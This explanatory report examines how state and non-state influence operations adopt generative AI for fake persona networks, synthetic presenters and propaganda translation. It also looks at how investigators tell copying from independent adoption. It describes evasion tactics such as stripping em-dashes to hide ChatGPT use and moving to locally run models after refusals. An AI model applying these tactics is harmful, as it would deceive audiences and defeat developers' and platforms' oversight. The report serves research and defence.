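# How AI-enabled influence tactics spread among state and non-state actors

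## Influence operations and the three techniques at issue

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or politics that hides who is behind it or what they want. Governments, private firms, political movements and people seeking advertising income run them, mostly on social media and on websites built for the purpose. Many of these operators now use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, and three uses recur. They run persona networks, which are sets of invented online identities managed together but made to look like separate people. They make synthetic media, which are images, audio or video that AI has produced or altered. They also translate propaganda into languages they write badly or not at all.

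Operators with no known connection often use these techniques in much the same way. One may have seen and copied another (imitation), or each may have separately started using the same tool once it was available to anyone (independent adoption). The two look alike from outside, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an operation works and who can see each part of it.

### What separates an influence operation from other persuasion

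Influence operations differ from open propaganda because they involve concealment. When the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN publishes an article under its own logo, readers know whose view they are getting. In August 2025 the network-analysis firm Graphika found 11 websites and 16 companion social media accounts, very likely located in China, that published summaries and translations of CGTN's articles while obscuring the source. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) count this as an influence operation, although CGTN had published the underlying articles openly.

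The line with ordinary persuasion is harder to draw. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as giving people reasons or information to weigh, coercion as threatening them, and manipulation as shaping their decision without their awareness, often by planting a false belief. That false belief can be solely about who is speaking. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who posted comments blaming data centres for rising household electricity costs, next to links to legitimate news stories. Real Americans make the same argument, but these comments came from accounts that posed as Americans and were run by people in China.

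Someone who passes on a false story in good faith conceals nothing and is spreading misinformation. Disinformation is false material that someone spreads deliberately. The essay collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022) follows this distinction. The two mix in practice because an operation can recruit sincere people. PeaceData, a website that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, commissioned articles from freelance writers who did not know whom they were working for.

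Some writers use the term "influence operation" more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes a scale of acceptability based on how transparent the origin is, how good the content is, and what the audience is urged to do. In this broader sense, an influence operation can be fairly open and fairly harmless. AI and social media companies mostly enforce against operations in the narrower sense, which requires concealment.

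### Who runs them

An operator is whoever runs an influence operation, regardless of who pays for it. State agencies, such as Russian military intelligence, run operations as part of their regular duties. Contractors are private firms or freelancers that run them for paying clients. Musulan and colleagues cite a tally of about $60 million in such contracts between 2009 and 2020, which is probably an undercount. Political and religious movements run operations to promote a cause, often with volunteers. Extremist groups mix covert persuasion with open threats. Some operators only want advertising income, like the entrepreneurs in Veles, North Macedonia, who built websites and Facebook groups around the 2016 US election.

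These categories overlap. The people behind the data-centre comments probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. In the collection by Jackson and colleagues, Jacob Wallis describes a Chinese state-linked network from 2019 whose accounts had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support and adult entertainment. His team suspected that a go-between had bought them on a market for used accounts. If so, commercial spammers and a state operation used the same accounts for unrelated purposes.

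### The work, stage by stage

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations, from espionage to scams, into a chain of ten links. An operator acquires assets, disguises them, gathers information, plans, tests a platform's defences, evades detection, posts to no particular audience, posts to chosen audiences, takes over other people's accounts, and tries to survive exposure. Not every operation goes through all ten. The chain leaves out whatever an investigator can only guess at, such as strategic aims, and has no link for reporting to a client. Five stages are enough to show where AI comes in: choosing a target, building accounts, making content, distributing it, and reporting to the client.

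Choosing a target was, and partly still is, clerical work. According to the US Department of Justice, the Internet Research Agency tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments their posts drew. A language model can do some of the reading this work requires. The operators of the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT for public information about a Chinese dissident, and then for insults to post at him, which it refused to write.

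Operators build persona networks when they set up accounts. Each invented person needs an email address or phone number, an internet connection that hides the operator's country, a face, a biography and a history of posts. Operators used to use stolen photos for the faces and write everything else by hand. Careful ones gave a persona matching accounts on several platforms, which investigators call backstopping. Operators turned to AI for faces before they used it for writing. PeaceData used computer-generated portraits in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Later, the Chinese contractor's staff posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States, and asked ChatGPT in Chinese to write these people's posts in English. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms.

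AI can produce a persona's opinions with almost no effort, but it has not supplied the phone numbers, connections or accounts needed to maintain the persona. The same staff wrote work reports about creating backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

Influence campaigns once had to hire writers or copy existing text to produce content. PeaceData, for example, advertised on job forums and paid its contributors through PayPal. Copying is cheaper, but Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues noted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) that repeated text frequently exposes campaigns. They expected language models to remove this clue by wording each message differently. Copying continues, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a sham think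 tank, the International Burke Institute, whose promoters wrote their social media posts with ChatGPT. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

Synthetic media also belongs to this stage. A news-style video used to require a presenter, a camera and an editor, and a doctored photograph required someone skilled with image software. Operators can now rent an AI-generated presenter instead. In 2023 the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage circulated videos with AI-generated news anchors, which Graphika judged were almost certainly made with a commercial video platform. Another pro-Chinese network, Shadow Play, combined AI voiceovers with stock footage and produced more than 4,500 video essays. These tools save labour and time, but there is much less sign that they improve quality. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy were still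 finding stiff presenters, broken text and lips out of sync with the words.

Influence operations used to have to pay for translation or do it badly. PeaceData recruited a professional translator and native-language authors. Spamouflage worked without them, and in 2020 it gave one video the headline "Humanitariandisaster,theU S epidemiccontinuestodeteriorate". A language model can produce a passable translation from one prompt and rewrite the text in the same step. The Russia-linked operation CopyCop used such models to plagiarise, translate and edit articles from mainstream outlets, and its sham fact-checking sites published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

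Operators do not always use the better translation tool, even when it is available. An article on the Burke Institute's website called Germany's former three-party government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably put a Slavic draft through machine translation. Operators also translate material into their own language. One of the Russian operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian summaries of foreign-facing Telegram channels, presumably for someone who could not read them or had no time to.

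Generated content seems to matter least in distribution. An operator can buy advertisements, use hashtags that the intended audience follows, post into sympathetic groups or pitch articles to editors. Or it can do what Nimmo and Hutchins call "post and pray" and leave users to stumble on the material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-written posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts already were. The comparison is observational, but unlike most comparisons between operations, it holds the method of writing roughly constant.

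The last step is reporting to the operation's funder, who may never look at the accounts and wants some proof of work. Operators now use AI to draft these reports too. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". This revealed to OpenAI a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Such reports are unusually informative, but because operators are describing their own success, their claims about results deserve more suspicion than their descriptions of methods.

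At any point, a social media or AI company can remove an operator's accounts, which is called a takedown. Many operators then rebuild. After Twitter removed one Spamouflage persona, the operators acquired existing Twitter accounts, gave them the persona's name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account."

### Actor, behaviour and content

Investigators often sort their findings under three headings from François (2019), *Actors, Behaviors, Content*. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the deception. Behaviour covers the methods that let a few people pass for many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Content is what the audience reads, hears or sees. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes a fourth heading, distribution.

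A company can act on one of these headings alone. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it did so because they had used fake accounts in a coordinated way, not because of what they had posted. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs among the posts. Persona networks fall under behaviour. Synthetic media and translation fall mostly under content, although a generated portrait serves as part of a persona.

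Under this scheme, a technique has spread when a second actor uses the same behaviour or the same way of making content. Establishing that requires attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, which careful investigators state with a degree of confidence. It is easy to mistake one actor for two, or two for one. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that an account in one Chinese network had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. That could mean one operator, two cooperating operators or one copying the other, and OpenAI did not consider the overlap enough to connect the two conclusively.

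François also stressed that access to the evidence is uneven. Anyone can look at content, but the signs of coordinated behaviour and of a common actor are mostly in the platforms' records, and outsiders can recover only some of them.

### Hosted and open-weight models

AI adds another set of records, and whether anyone holds them depends on the kind of model. A hosted model is one that people use through its developer's service, such as ChatGPT. Prompts and answers pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can see the language an operator writes in, the drafts, the requests for edits and sometimes whole planning documents. The developer can refuse a request or ban the account, but it does not automatically see how the output is used. To learn where a comment was posted, its investigators have to find the text on a social media platform.

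Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer sees no prompts and has no account to ban. Users can also fine-tune the model, or retrain it for a particular task, which Goldstein and colleagues expected to be cheaper than building a larger, more general model.

In both cases, the social media company sees accounts, connections and finished posts. It will struggle to tell whether a language model wrote the posts, or which model did, unless an AI developer helps. An outside researcher has even less evidence, usually just the public posts and any mistakes the operator left in them.

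Operators can use both kinds of model, so a refusal from one may not stop them. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Moving to another model or platform after a refusal or a ban is called displacement. The same reports described locally run models, especially Chinese ones, as part of the wider programme, so OpenAI saw only part of the work and could not measure how large that part was. Yet the two Chinese networks in OpenAI's June report used a hosted American model to attack American technology policy, and OpenAI could not say why they preferred it.

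### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale so that investigators could compare influence operations while still uncovering them. It uses six categories to rate how far content travelled beyond the operation's own accounts. A "community" here is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readership. The requirements and examples below come from Nimmo's essay in Jackson and colleagues' collection.

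| Category | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost only one another |
| 2 | Several platforms with no breakout on any, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
| 3 | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts |
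| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity, including a politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting leaked papers that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| 6 | A direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged |

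Nimmo meant the scale to measure potential impact, since content must be seen to succeed but may not change the minds of those who see it. He also advised rating a campaign at particular moments rather than as a whole, because Spamouflage was in Category Two for most of its existence but jumped to Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister reposted a video.

Audience size alone does not determine the category. A partisan page with thousands of convinced followers can be in Category One. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three, though its typical posts drew few views, because it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. The scale is still more usable than most alternatives. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks and found that only this one and DisinfoLab's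 own index gave clear instructions for measuring impact, with indicators and thresholds.

A more serious objection is that some operations do not seek a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites an influence-for-hire service that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exposed in April 2025. The service's personas aimed to build relationships and settle into communities, and Anthropic called for measures suited to that approach. A persona that spends a year becoming a trusted member of one forum would rate a One.

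The scale also measures how far content spreads, not how far techniques spread. Others may still adopt the method of an operation that reached almost nobody, particularly if they judge it by how easily it produces material for a work report.

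## How a technique can pass from one operator to another

Two operators can end up using the same technique through routes other than imitation and independent adoption. They may have hired the same people or bought accounts from the same seller, or their governments may have agreed to share what they know. A single contractor may also have run both campaigns, in which case there was only one operator. These routes can combine, but each should leave its own traces in timing, shared files or wording, and payments.

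| Route | Timing | Shared files or wording | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent adoption of a common tool | Operators start soon after a release or price cut, as ordinary users do | Only the marks that the tool itself leaves | Separate payments to one AI company, or none |
| Imitation after public exposure | The second operator starts after the report or news story | Details that the report printed, and no others | No link |
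| A contractor with several clients | Unrelated campaigns change method together | The same templates, code or accounts behind different messages | Several payers, one payee |
| Staff or successor organisations | A gap after a closure or departure, then the old method again | Old templates, in-house jargon, revived personas | A new payer, familiar payees |
| Purchased accounts and infrastructure | An account abruptly changes name, language or subject | Common account histories or servers, but different writing | Separate buyers, one seller |
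| Cooperation between states | Joint activity around an agreed date | Unpublished drafts, target lists or training material | Government contracts, paid training or equipment |

Investigators rarely have complete evidence of how a technique passed from one operator to another. Payment records mostly come from courts and leaks. Dates are easier to get, but the public date is usually the date of discovery, so an operator exposed in March may have used a tool for a year longer than one exposed in January.

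### What each route involves

Fraud is a good place to look for independent adoption because fraudsters have no political reason to study propagandists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that drew people into WhatsApp groups where about six accounts were discussing investments. One account posed as the expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the entire conversation in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate it in a single block. They may have picked up the idea of a persona network with AI translation from political operators, but they could also have arrived at it on their own, since they too needed to look like many people in a foreign language and had the same tool.

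A tool's country of origin is weak evidence that anyone there helped the operator using it. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) describes Russia's use of Chinese AI to spread lies about the war, but a Russian operator can download an open-weight Chinese model without asking anyone in China.

Once a method is public, it is very hard to tell whether a new user copied it or developed it independently. Hacking is one example. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI that carried out attacks largely autonomously. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the method had since spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic also noted that free software such as PentAGI gives much of the same tooling to anyone who downloads it. A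 lone hacker in 2026 could have learned the method from Anthropic's account, got it ready-made from the software, or worked it out unaided.

Operators seem to read what investigators publish about them. Stop News, a Russian operation with websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain, made unusually heavy use of AI-generated images until OpenAI and Meta exposed it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, later judged that its use of such images had fallen drastically since those reports. OpenAI saw the same change when the operators came back in 2025, but without VIGINUM's assessment it could not have ruled out that they had moved the image work to another company's model. In this case, an operator reacted to its own exposure. To show that a rival had learned from the same reports, an investigator would want a prompt or planning memo in which the rival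 mentions them.

When one contractor runs five campaigns, all five can share a technique that never passed between operators. The accounts behind Stop News were used to write both articles criticising France's role in Africa and advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI thought this mixture was consistent with a marketing company selling both services. A client can also instruct a contractor. In the campaign OpenAI calls Trolling Stone, a for-hire operator in Pakistan worked from written instructions that included a daily quota of posts for each fake account.

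When staff move, they take skills with them that no public report describes. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed Dark Clark, a Russian operation against Latin American countries. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) says the disclosure raised the question of a link to the organisation once controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the financier of the Internet Research Agency. Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over that organisation. The link is so far only a possibility, but if it is real, the same organisation has carried on under new management, which would be enough to explain any likeness between Dark Clark and Prigozhin's older campaigns.

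An Iranian case is also unresolved. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five ChatGPT accounts whose tweets and articles appeared on websites and social media accounts that others had tied to two separately named Iranian operations. The two operations may have shared employees or a supplier, or they may have been a single organisation that outsiders mistook for two.

Buying an account gives an operator followers and a history but doesn't teach the operator how to use them. The account's earlier use is often visible. For example, a Facebook page in the Russian operation that OpenAI calls No Bell changed its name from "Farmtown5" to "Kenya Watchtower". Two buyers who use the same seller can look like partners even if they don't know about each other. Buying accounts is therefore more likely to mislead investigators about who is connected than to spread a technique, unless sellers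 also supply software or instructions.

Deliberate cooperation between states is the most serious possibility but has the weakest evidence. The Washington think tank CEPA examined Russian and Chinese information operations and found that the two countries' state media frequently republish each other, and that their governments hold a joint media forum, though with limited effect. It found no clear evidence of active collusion. CEPA still calls the similar messaging more than a coincidence, while accepting that similar goals "may independently lead them to similar actions". Both views are plausible, because a Chinese editor can republish a Russian story without an agreement. There are firmer examples of these governments supporting each other in repression, where equipment has to come from a supplier and so leaves more evidence than a shared idea does. *Testing the Limits* (Sheives, Cooley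 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran used Chinese and Russian technology to suppress mass protests.

### How authoritarian governments learn from each other

Political scientists have studied this kind of transmission since before generative AI existed. *Authoritarian Learning* (Hall and Ambrosio, 2017) uses the term for regimes that choose survival strategies based on what worked and failed for other governments. *Diffusion-Proofing* (Koesel and Bunce, 2013) traces how Russian and Chinese leaders responded to uprisings elsewhere, including the Arab revolts of 2011, with measures meant to prevent similar ones at home. These leaders learned from the fall of other rulers without being taught by them.

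The usual claim about online influence is that Russia went first and others followed. *From Free Speech to False Speech* (2025), a comparative study of Russian and Chinese campaigns against democracies, argues that the two countries learn from each other, although their approaches differ. Russia relies more on direct manipulation, which it has long used, while China's approach grew out of censorship and heavy investment in technology. The study also cites the political scientist Shanthi Kalathil's suggestion that the Russian state serves as a model for other authoritarian governments. It draws on public reports, archives, news coverage and case studies. These sources can show that one government acted before another and that their methods are similar, but they are much less suited to showing that officials in one government studied the other and changed their plans as a result.

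The case for copying is stronger where governments publish what they do. Sheives and colleagues describe other regimes as copying China and Russia in repressing exiles, and also point to copycat laws restricting foreign funding of civic groups. A law has a date and an official text, so anyone can compare two laws and look for borrowed clauses, whereas a covert operation's manual is normally secret. The finding about laws makes it more plausible that the same governments also copy influence techniques, but it doesn't show that they do.

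In the strict sense, a government learns when evidence changes its view of what works. Evidence about whether influence operations work is poor, since so much of it comes from operators' own work reports. A government might well adopt a technique because a powerful state uses it, or because it looks modern in a briefing. Such imitation would spread ineffective techniques as readily as effective ones.

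### Cost, organisation and who adopts

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory offers a way to predict who will take up an innovation, however it spreads. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that adoption depends on how much the innovation costs and how far an organisation must change its recruitment, training and habits to use it well. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required extensive organisational change, and few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost very little, but armed groups had to reorganise to use it. Horowitz found that older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it, and that groups with ties to earlier adopters were more likely to.

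Asking a hosted model to translate an article scores low on both counts, because a subscription is cheap and the person who used to do the translating can type the prompt. The theory would therefore predict rapid adoption by nearly everyone, including old bureaucracies that normally resist change. OpenAI's observations fit this prediction. Across different types of operation, the people it banned repeatedly used AI for work they already did and seldom designed new work around it. But OpenAI sees only people who use its own service, and a hosted service is the easy way to adopt AI, so it would tend to find easy adoptions.

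Running hundreds of convincing personas for a year is harder, because someone still has to manage the accounts and staff and rebuild after takedowns. Running open-weight models privately also requires computers and engineers. For these operations, the theory predicts fewer adopters and an advantage for new organisations that have no established routines to protect.

How hard a technique is to learn also suggests how it will spread. If it takes no training, separate operators can pick it up on their own, so similarities between them are weak evidence that one learned it from another. If it takes months of practice, experienced people probably have to bring it, which makes contractors and former staff more plausible sources. This reasoning extends Horowitz's argument beyond the cases it was based on, which were large military innovations that rivals could usually see. A covert operator's adoption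 of a technique may stay hidden for years, and a difficult technique can become easy once somebody sells it as a product.

### The 2023 forecast

Goldstein and colleagues made their predictions before most of this evidence existed. Their work began with a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, and they published the results in January 2023, some weeks after ChatGPT's release. Much of their argument was about cost. If language models made propaganda cheaper, more people would find it worth producing, and operators would become more varied. Firms that ran campaigns for hire and automated their writing would gain an advantage over those that did not, so clients would outsource more. Campaigns would grow because the work of writing would no longer limit their size. The researchers also expected new tactics, above all chatbots that could argue with people one to one, and more persuasive messages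 from operators who knew little about their audience's language or culture.

They were highly confident that language models would be useful to influence operations, but much less sure how. The unknowns they listed included when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public and whether governments or industries would develop norms against using models for propaganda.

By late 2026, the forecast appeared to be right about variety, but the evidence was limited. The nine influence cases in Anthropic's September report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. These cases show only where one company found misuse of its own models. Showing that the number of operators had grown would require a comparable count from before 2023 and a way to separate new operators from old ones that had merely started using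 AI. The prediction about outsourcing is also hard to test. Contractors turn up repeatedly, as they did before, but nobody has a reliable figure for their share of the work. The operations that OpenAI describes mostly used AI for familiar tactics rather than new ones.

The predicted effect on audiences also remains unsettled. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the forecast, returned to the subject in October 2026. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) holds that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that questions remain about whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

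The forecast hardly depends on operators imitating one another. Lower prices would lead more operators to use similar methods even if none of them ever looked at what the others were doing. So if the forecast proves accurate, that would be little evidence of copying.

### Why likeness does not prove copying

People who study influence operations often conclude that one operator borrowed a technique from another when the two may have developed it independently. The anthropologist Edward Tylor may have made the opposite mistake in 1888, when he presented a comparison of marriage customs among more than 300 peoples and argued from the pattern that certain customs belonged together. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent. If neighbouring peoples had borrowed a custom from one another, or inherited it from common ancestors, Tylor had counted one event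 many times. This became known as Galton's problem.

Readers of public reports can mistake one operator for two. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI then linked to the actor behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Without that link, the two companies' reports would have seemed to describe separate operators with similar habits, and a reader might have concluded that a technique had spread.

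Two operators may also share a technique because both took it from an older source. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation together because the activity involved invented journalists and a sham think tank. But Soviet intelligence used front organisations long before either operation existed, and anyone who wants to hide can adopt the idea. The resemblance alone gives little reason to think that Iran's operators were watching Russia's.

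A trait is weak evidence of copying if many independent users also have it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 operators use some AI technique, and that 100 of them copied it from another operator while 900 took it up independently. The probability that any one of them copied it is then 10%. Now suppose that a certain trait appears in 90% of the copiers and 40% of the independent users. That means 90 copiers and 360 independent users have the trait. Copiers make up 20% of these 450 operators, so finding the trait raises the probability of copying from 10% to only 20%.

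If the trait appears in just 1% of independent users, 90 copiers still have it but only 9 independent users do, and the probability of copying rises to about 91%. The probability rises because the trait is rarer among independent users, while it is equally common among copiers in both cases. Investigators seldom know how common a trait is among independent users, because they spend their time on suspicious accounts and have little reason to survey innocent ones.

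The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An investigator who thought copying and independent development equally likely would raise the probability of copying from 50% to about 69% on seeing the common trait, and might consider the suspicion confirmed. Nobody has measured the true starting odds for any AI technique.

Additional similarities strengthen the case only if they are independent of each other. Four independent traits, each with the same 90% and 40% frequencies, would together raise the probability from 10% to about 74%. But if all four come from one cause, such as a model's habits of punctuation and phrasing, anyone who uses the model will show them all, so they count as one trait and the probability rises only to 20%.

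### The em-dash example

ChatGPT's frequent use of the em-dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, provides a real trait to test. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that scammers probably based in Cambodia had asked ChatGPT to leave em-dashes out of its text, or had apparently deleted them by hand before posting. By February 2026 OpenAI had seen the same thing in Trolling Stone and No Bell. The three groups had different aims and worked in different parts of the world, but all of them tried to hide this sign that they had used ChatGPT.

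The propagandists may not have learned this trick from criminals. People online had been discussing em-dashes as a sign of AI writing for months before OpenAI's first report, and OpenAI concluded that the scammers were probably aware of that discussion. Anyone else who wanted to hide their use of ChatGPT could have learned the trick there too. The trait is therefore probably much closer to the 40% case than to the 1% case, and it barely changes the odds.

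Not all operators remove the dashes. OpenAI named one operation from China "Nine—emdash Line" partly because its posts kept them. Some operators therefore either missed the discussion about dashes or did not care. Their proportion is unknown, because OpenAI has described the cases where it noticed the dashes disappearing but not how many operations it checked. It can check only where it has ChatGPT's original text to compare with the published version, or a prompt that asks for the change.

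In one No Bell article on a Ghanaian website, someone had removed the dashes and left garbled sentences. Such errors are weak evidence of a connection between operators, because anyone who deletes dashes carelessly can produce them. A long prompt with the same odd misspelling in two operators' accounts would be far better evidence, unless the prompt was already circulating on a public forum, where both could have found it separately.

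## What outside investigators found on the open web

Outside researchers mostly use public posts and pages, and the technical traces in them, to work out which sites and accounts share an operator. They often have to guess how a technique reached that operator.

### How outsiders link sites and accounts

*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, tied twelve sham news sites to one operator. The sites shared security certificates, page designs, servers and invented authors, and a single installation of Matomo, a free analytics program, tracked their visitors. Sites that use the same certificate almost certainly have the same administrator, because a certificate works only with its secret key. Shared page designs are much weaker evidence, because unrelated sites can use the same template. Some CopyCop sites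 from 2025, for example, still carried a template's default masthead, "The World Times", which would also appear on the site of anyone else who forgot to change it.

CopyCop's operators were also careless with text. On one sham British site, more than 90 articles taken from the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde still contained an instruction to rewrite them "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Image files had Cyrillic names that matched headlines on the Russian news site Gazeta. Leftover instructions show that an operator used a language model and for what purpose. Competent operators delete them, so investigators find this kind of evidence mostly in careless operations.

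Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists 35 American-themed sites that the operators registered on one day, 29 January 2025, almost certainly on a single server. It also lists at least 43 throwaway email addresses behind the French-themed sites.

Social media accounts give outside investigators less evidence. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt, which it named PRISONBREAK. All the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of 2025. About half were registered with the same obscure email domain, which X displays in partly hidden form. The accounts posted mainly during working hours in the Middle East, and at least three-quarters of the posts came from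 X's website, although X is used mainly on phones. Few unrelated users would share all these traits, even though each is unremarkable on its own.

Chance events sometimes help investigators locate an operation. The Forward reported that the security company Cyabra noticed about 1,300 fake profiles posing as British users had stopped posting for 16 days in 2025, while war cut Iran's communications. The gap is good evidence that the people running the profiles were in Iran, but it does not show who employed them.

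### Synthetic presenters and voice-overs

Spamouflage began using AI-generated news anchors in late 2022, when it promoted two videos of a man and a woman reading the news in English for an invented broadcaster, Wolf News. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* reports that investigators first took the pair for hired actors, because an unconnected operation in Pakistan had paid commercial script readers for similar work. A reverse image search then found the same two faces in advertisements in several languages. In one, for a freight broker, the man introduces himself as an avatar. Both were stock characters, "Anna" and "Jason", in the catalogue of Synthesia, a British company. Subscriptions started at $30 a month, and the company's rules forbade political content. None of the Spamouflage videos had more than 300 views.

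Graphika had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of invented people. Within weeks it saw others adopt the same tactics, most recently in videos aimed at Burkina Faso. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* reports that Synthesia confirmed its technology had produced pro-military videos there.

The makers of the Burkina Faso videos probably adopted Synthesia independently, although the order of events suggests that they imitated Wolf News. Their videos appeared before Graphika published its findings, so they could not have got the idea from that report. They probably did not get it from Wolf News either, since almost nobody watched it. Both groups could find Synthesia's catalogue on their own, and nothing suggests that the company passed methods from one customer to another.

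In December 2023, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published *Shadow Play*, which describes a much larger user of AI. This network of at least 30 YouTube channels had gathered just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its video essays argued, for example, that China was winning its technology war with the United States. The network used AI voices and Synthesia avatars, and one account used an avatar from the Chinese company Sogou.

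ASPI thought the operator spoke Mandarin and might be a company with some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement, because its behaviour did not match that of any known state operator. The channels began publishing in mid-2022, some months before Wolf News appeared, so Shadow Play may not have followed Spamouflage. The simplest explanation is again that two operators bought the same product.

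Investigators disagree about whether real people watched the network's videos. ASPI saw signs of a genuine audience in the comments, and found that one of the network's claims, about Iran switching on a Chinese satellite system, had spread to X within hours. But it said only further work by YouTube could show whether the view counts were real. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined the same network and found videos with no comments, or with comments that probably came from fake accounts. YouTube removed 19 channels a day after ASPI contacted it, ten for coordinated deception and nine for spam, but the removals don't show whether the audience was real.

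Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found YouTube channels that resembled Shadow Play but praised India. Their videos played imitations of the voices of Arnold Schwarzenegger, Oprah Winfrey, Barack Obama and others over stock pictures. The imitations were poor and the videos drew few likes or comments, though view counts rose. The channels' creators could have copied Shadow Play, which had already been publicly reported. But independent adoption explains the resemblance at least as well, because the narrated video essay is a popular YouTube format, as ASPI pointed out, and the two networks share no known accounts, files or staff.

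### Cloned, rewritten and translated news sites

Meta exposed the Russian operation Doppelgänger in 2022. Screenshots in a US court filing show that its sites copied the look of the *Washington Post* and Fox News and used web addresses close to the real ones. Doppelgänger used AI to help fill these sites with articles, though cloning a site doesn't require AI. Meta and the US Treasury have linked the operation to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura.

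CopyCop mostly invented its newspapers, giving them names such as the *Miami Chronicle* and the *Boston Times*. By March 2024 its sites had published more than 19,000 articles, apparently on an automatic hourly schedule. Recorded Future exposed the network on 9 May 2024, and the operators registered 120 more sites between 10 and 12 May. They added at least 200 more in 2025, 141 of which posed as French outlets, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's election.

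Most of this output serves as cover for CopyCop's fabrications. Of the 35 American-themed sites, only six had carried those fabrications or drawn any mention on social media by September 2025. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news. People seem to have written the fabrications, such as the claim in the sham *London Crier* that Ukraine's president had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles. One post of that story got more than 250,000 views in a day. By contrast, Recorded Future found in June 2024 that CopyCop's new AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification.

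This division of labour may explain why investigators disagree about CopyCop's reach. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe minimal engagement, while Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale and have reached Category Five. Average engagement across thousands of filler articles will be low even if a few stories spread widely. AI helps those few stories mainly by filling the site with older articles, so that a reader who clicks around finds something resembling a newspaper.

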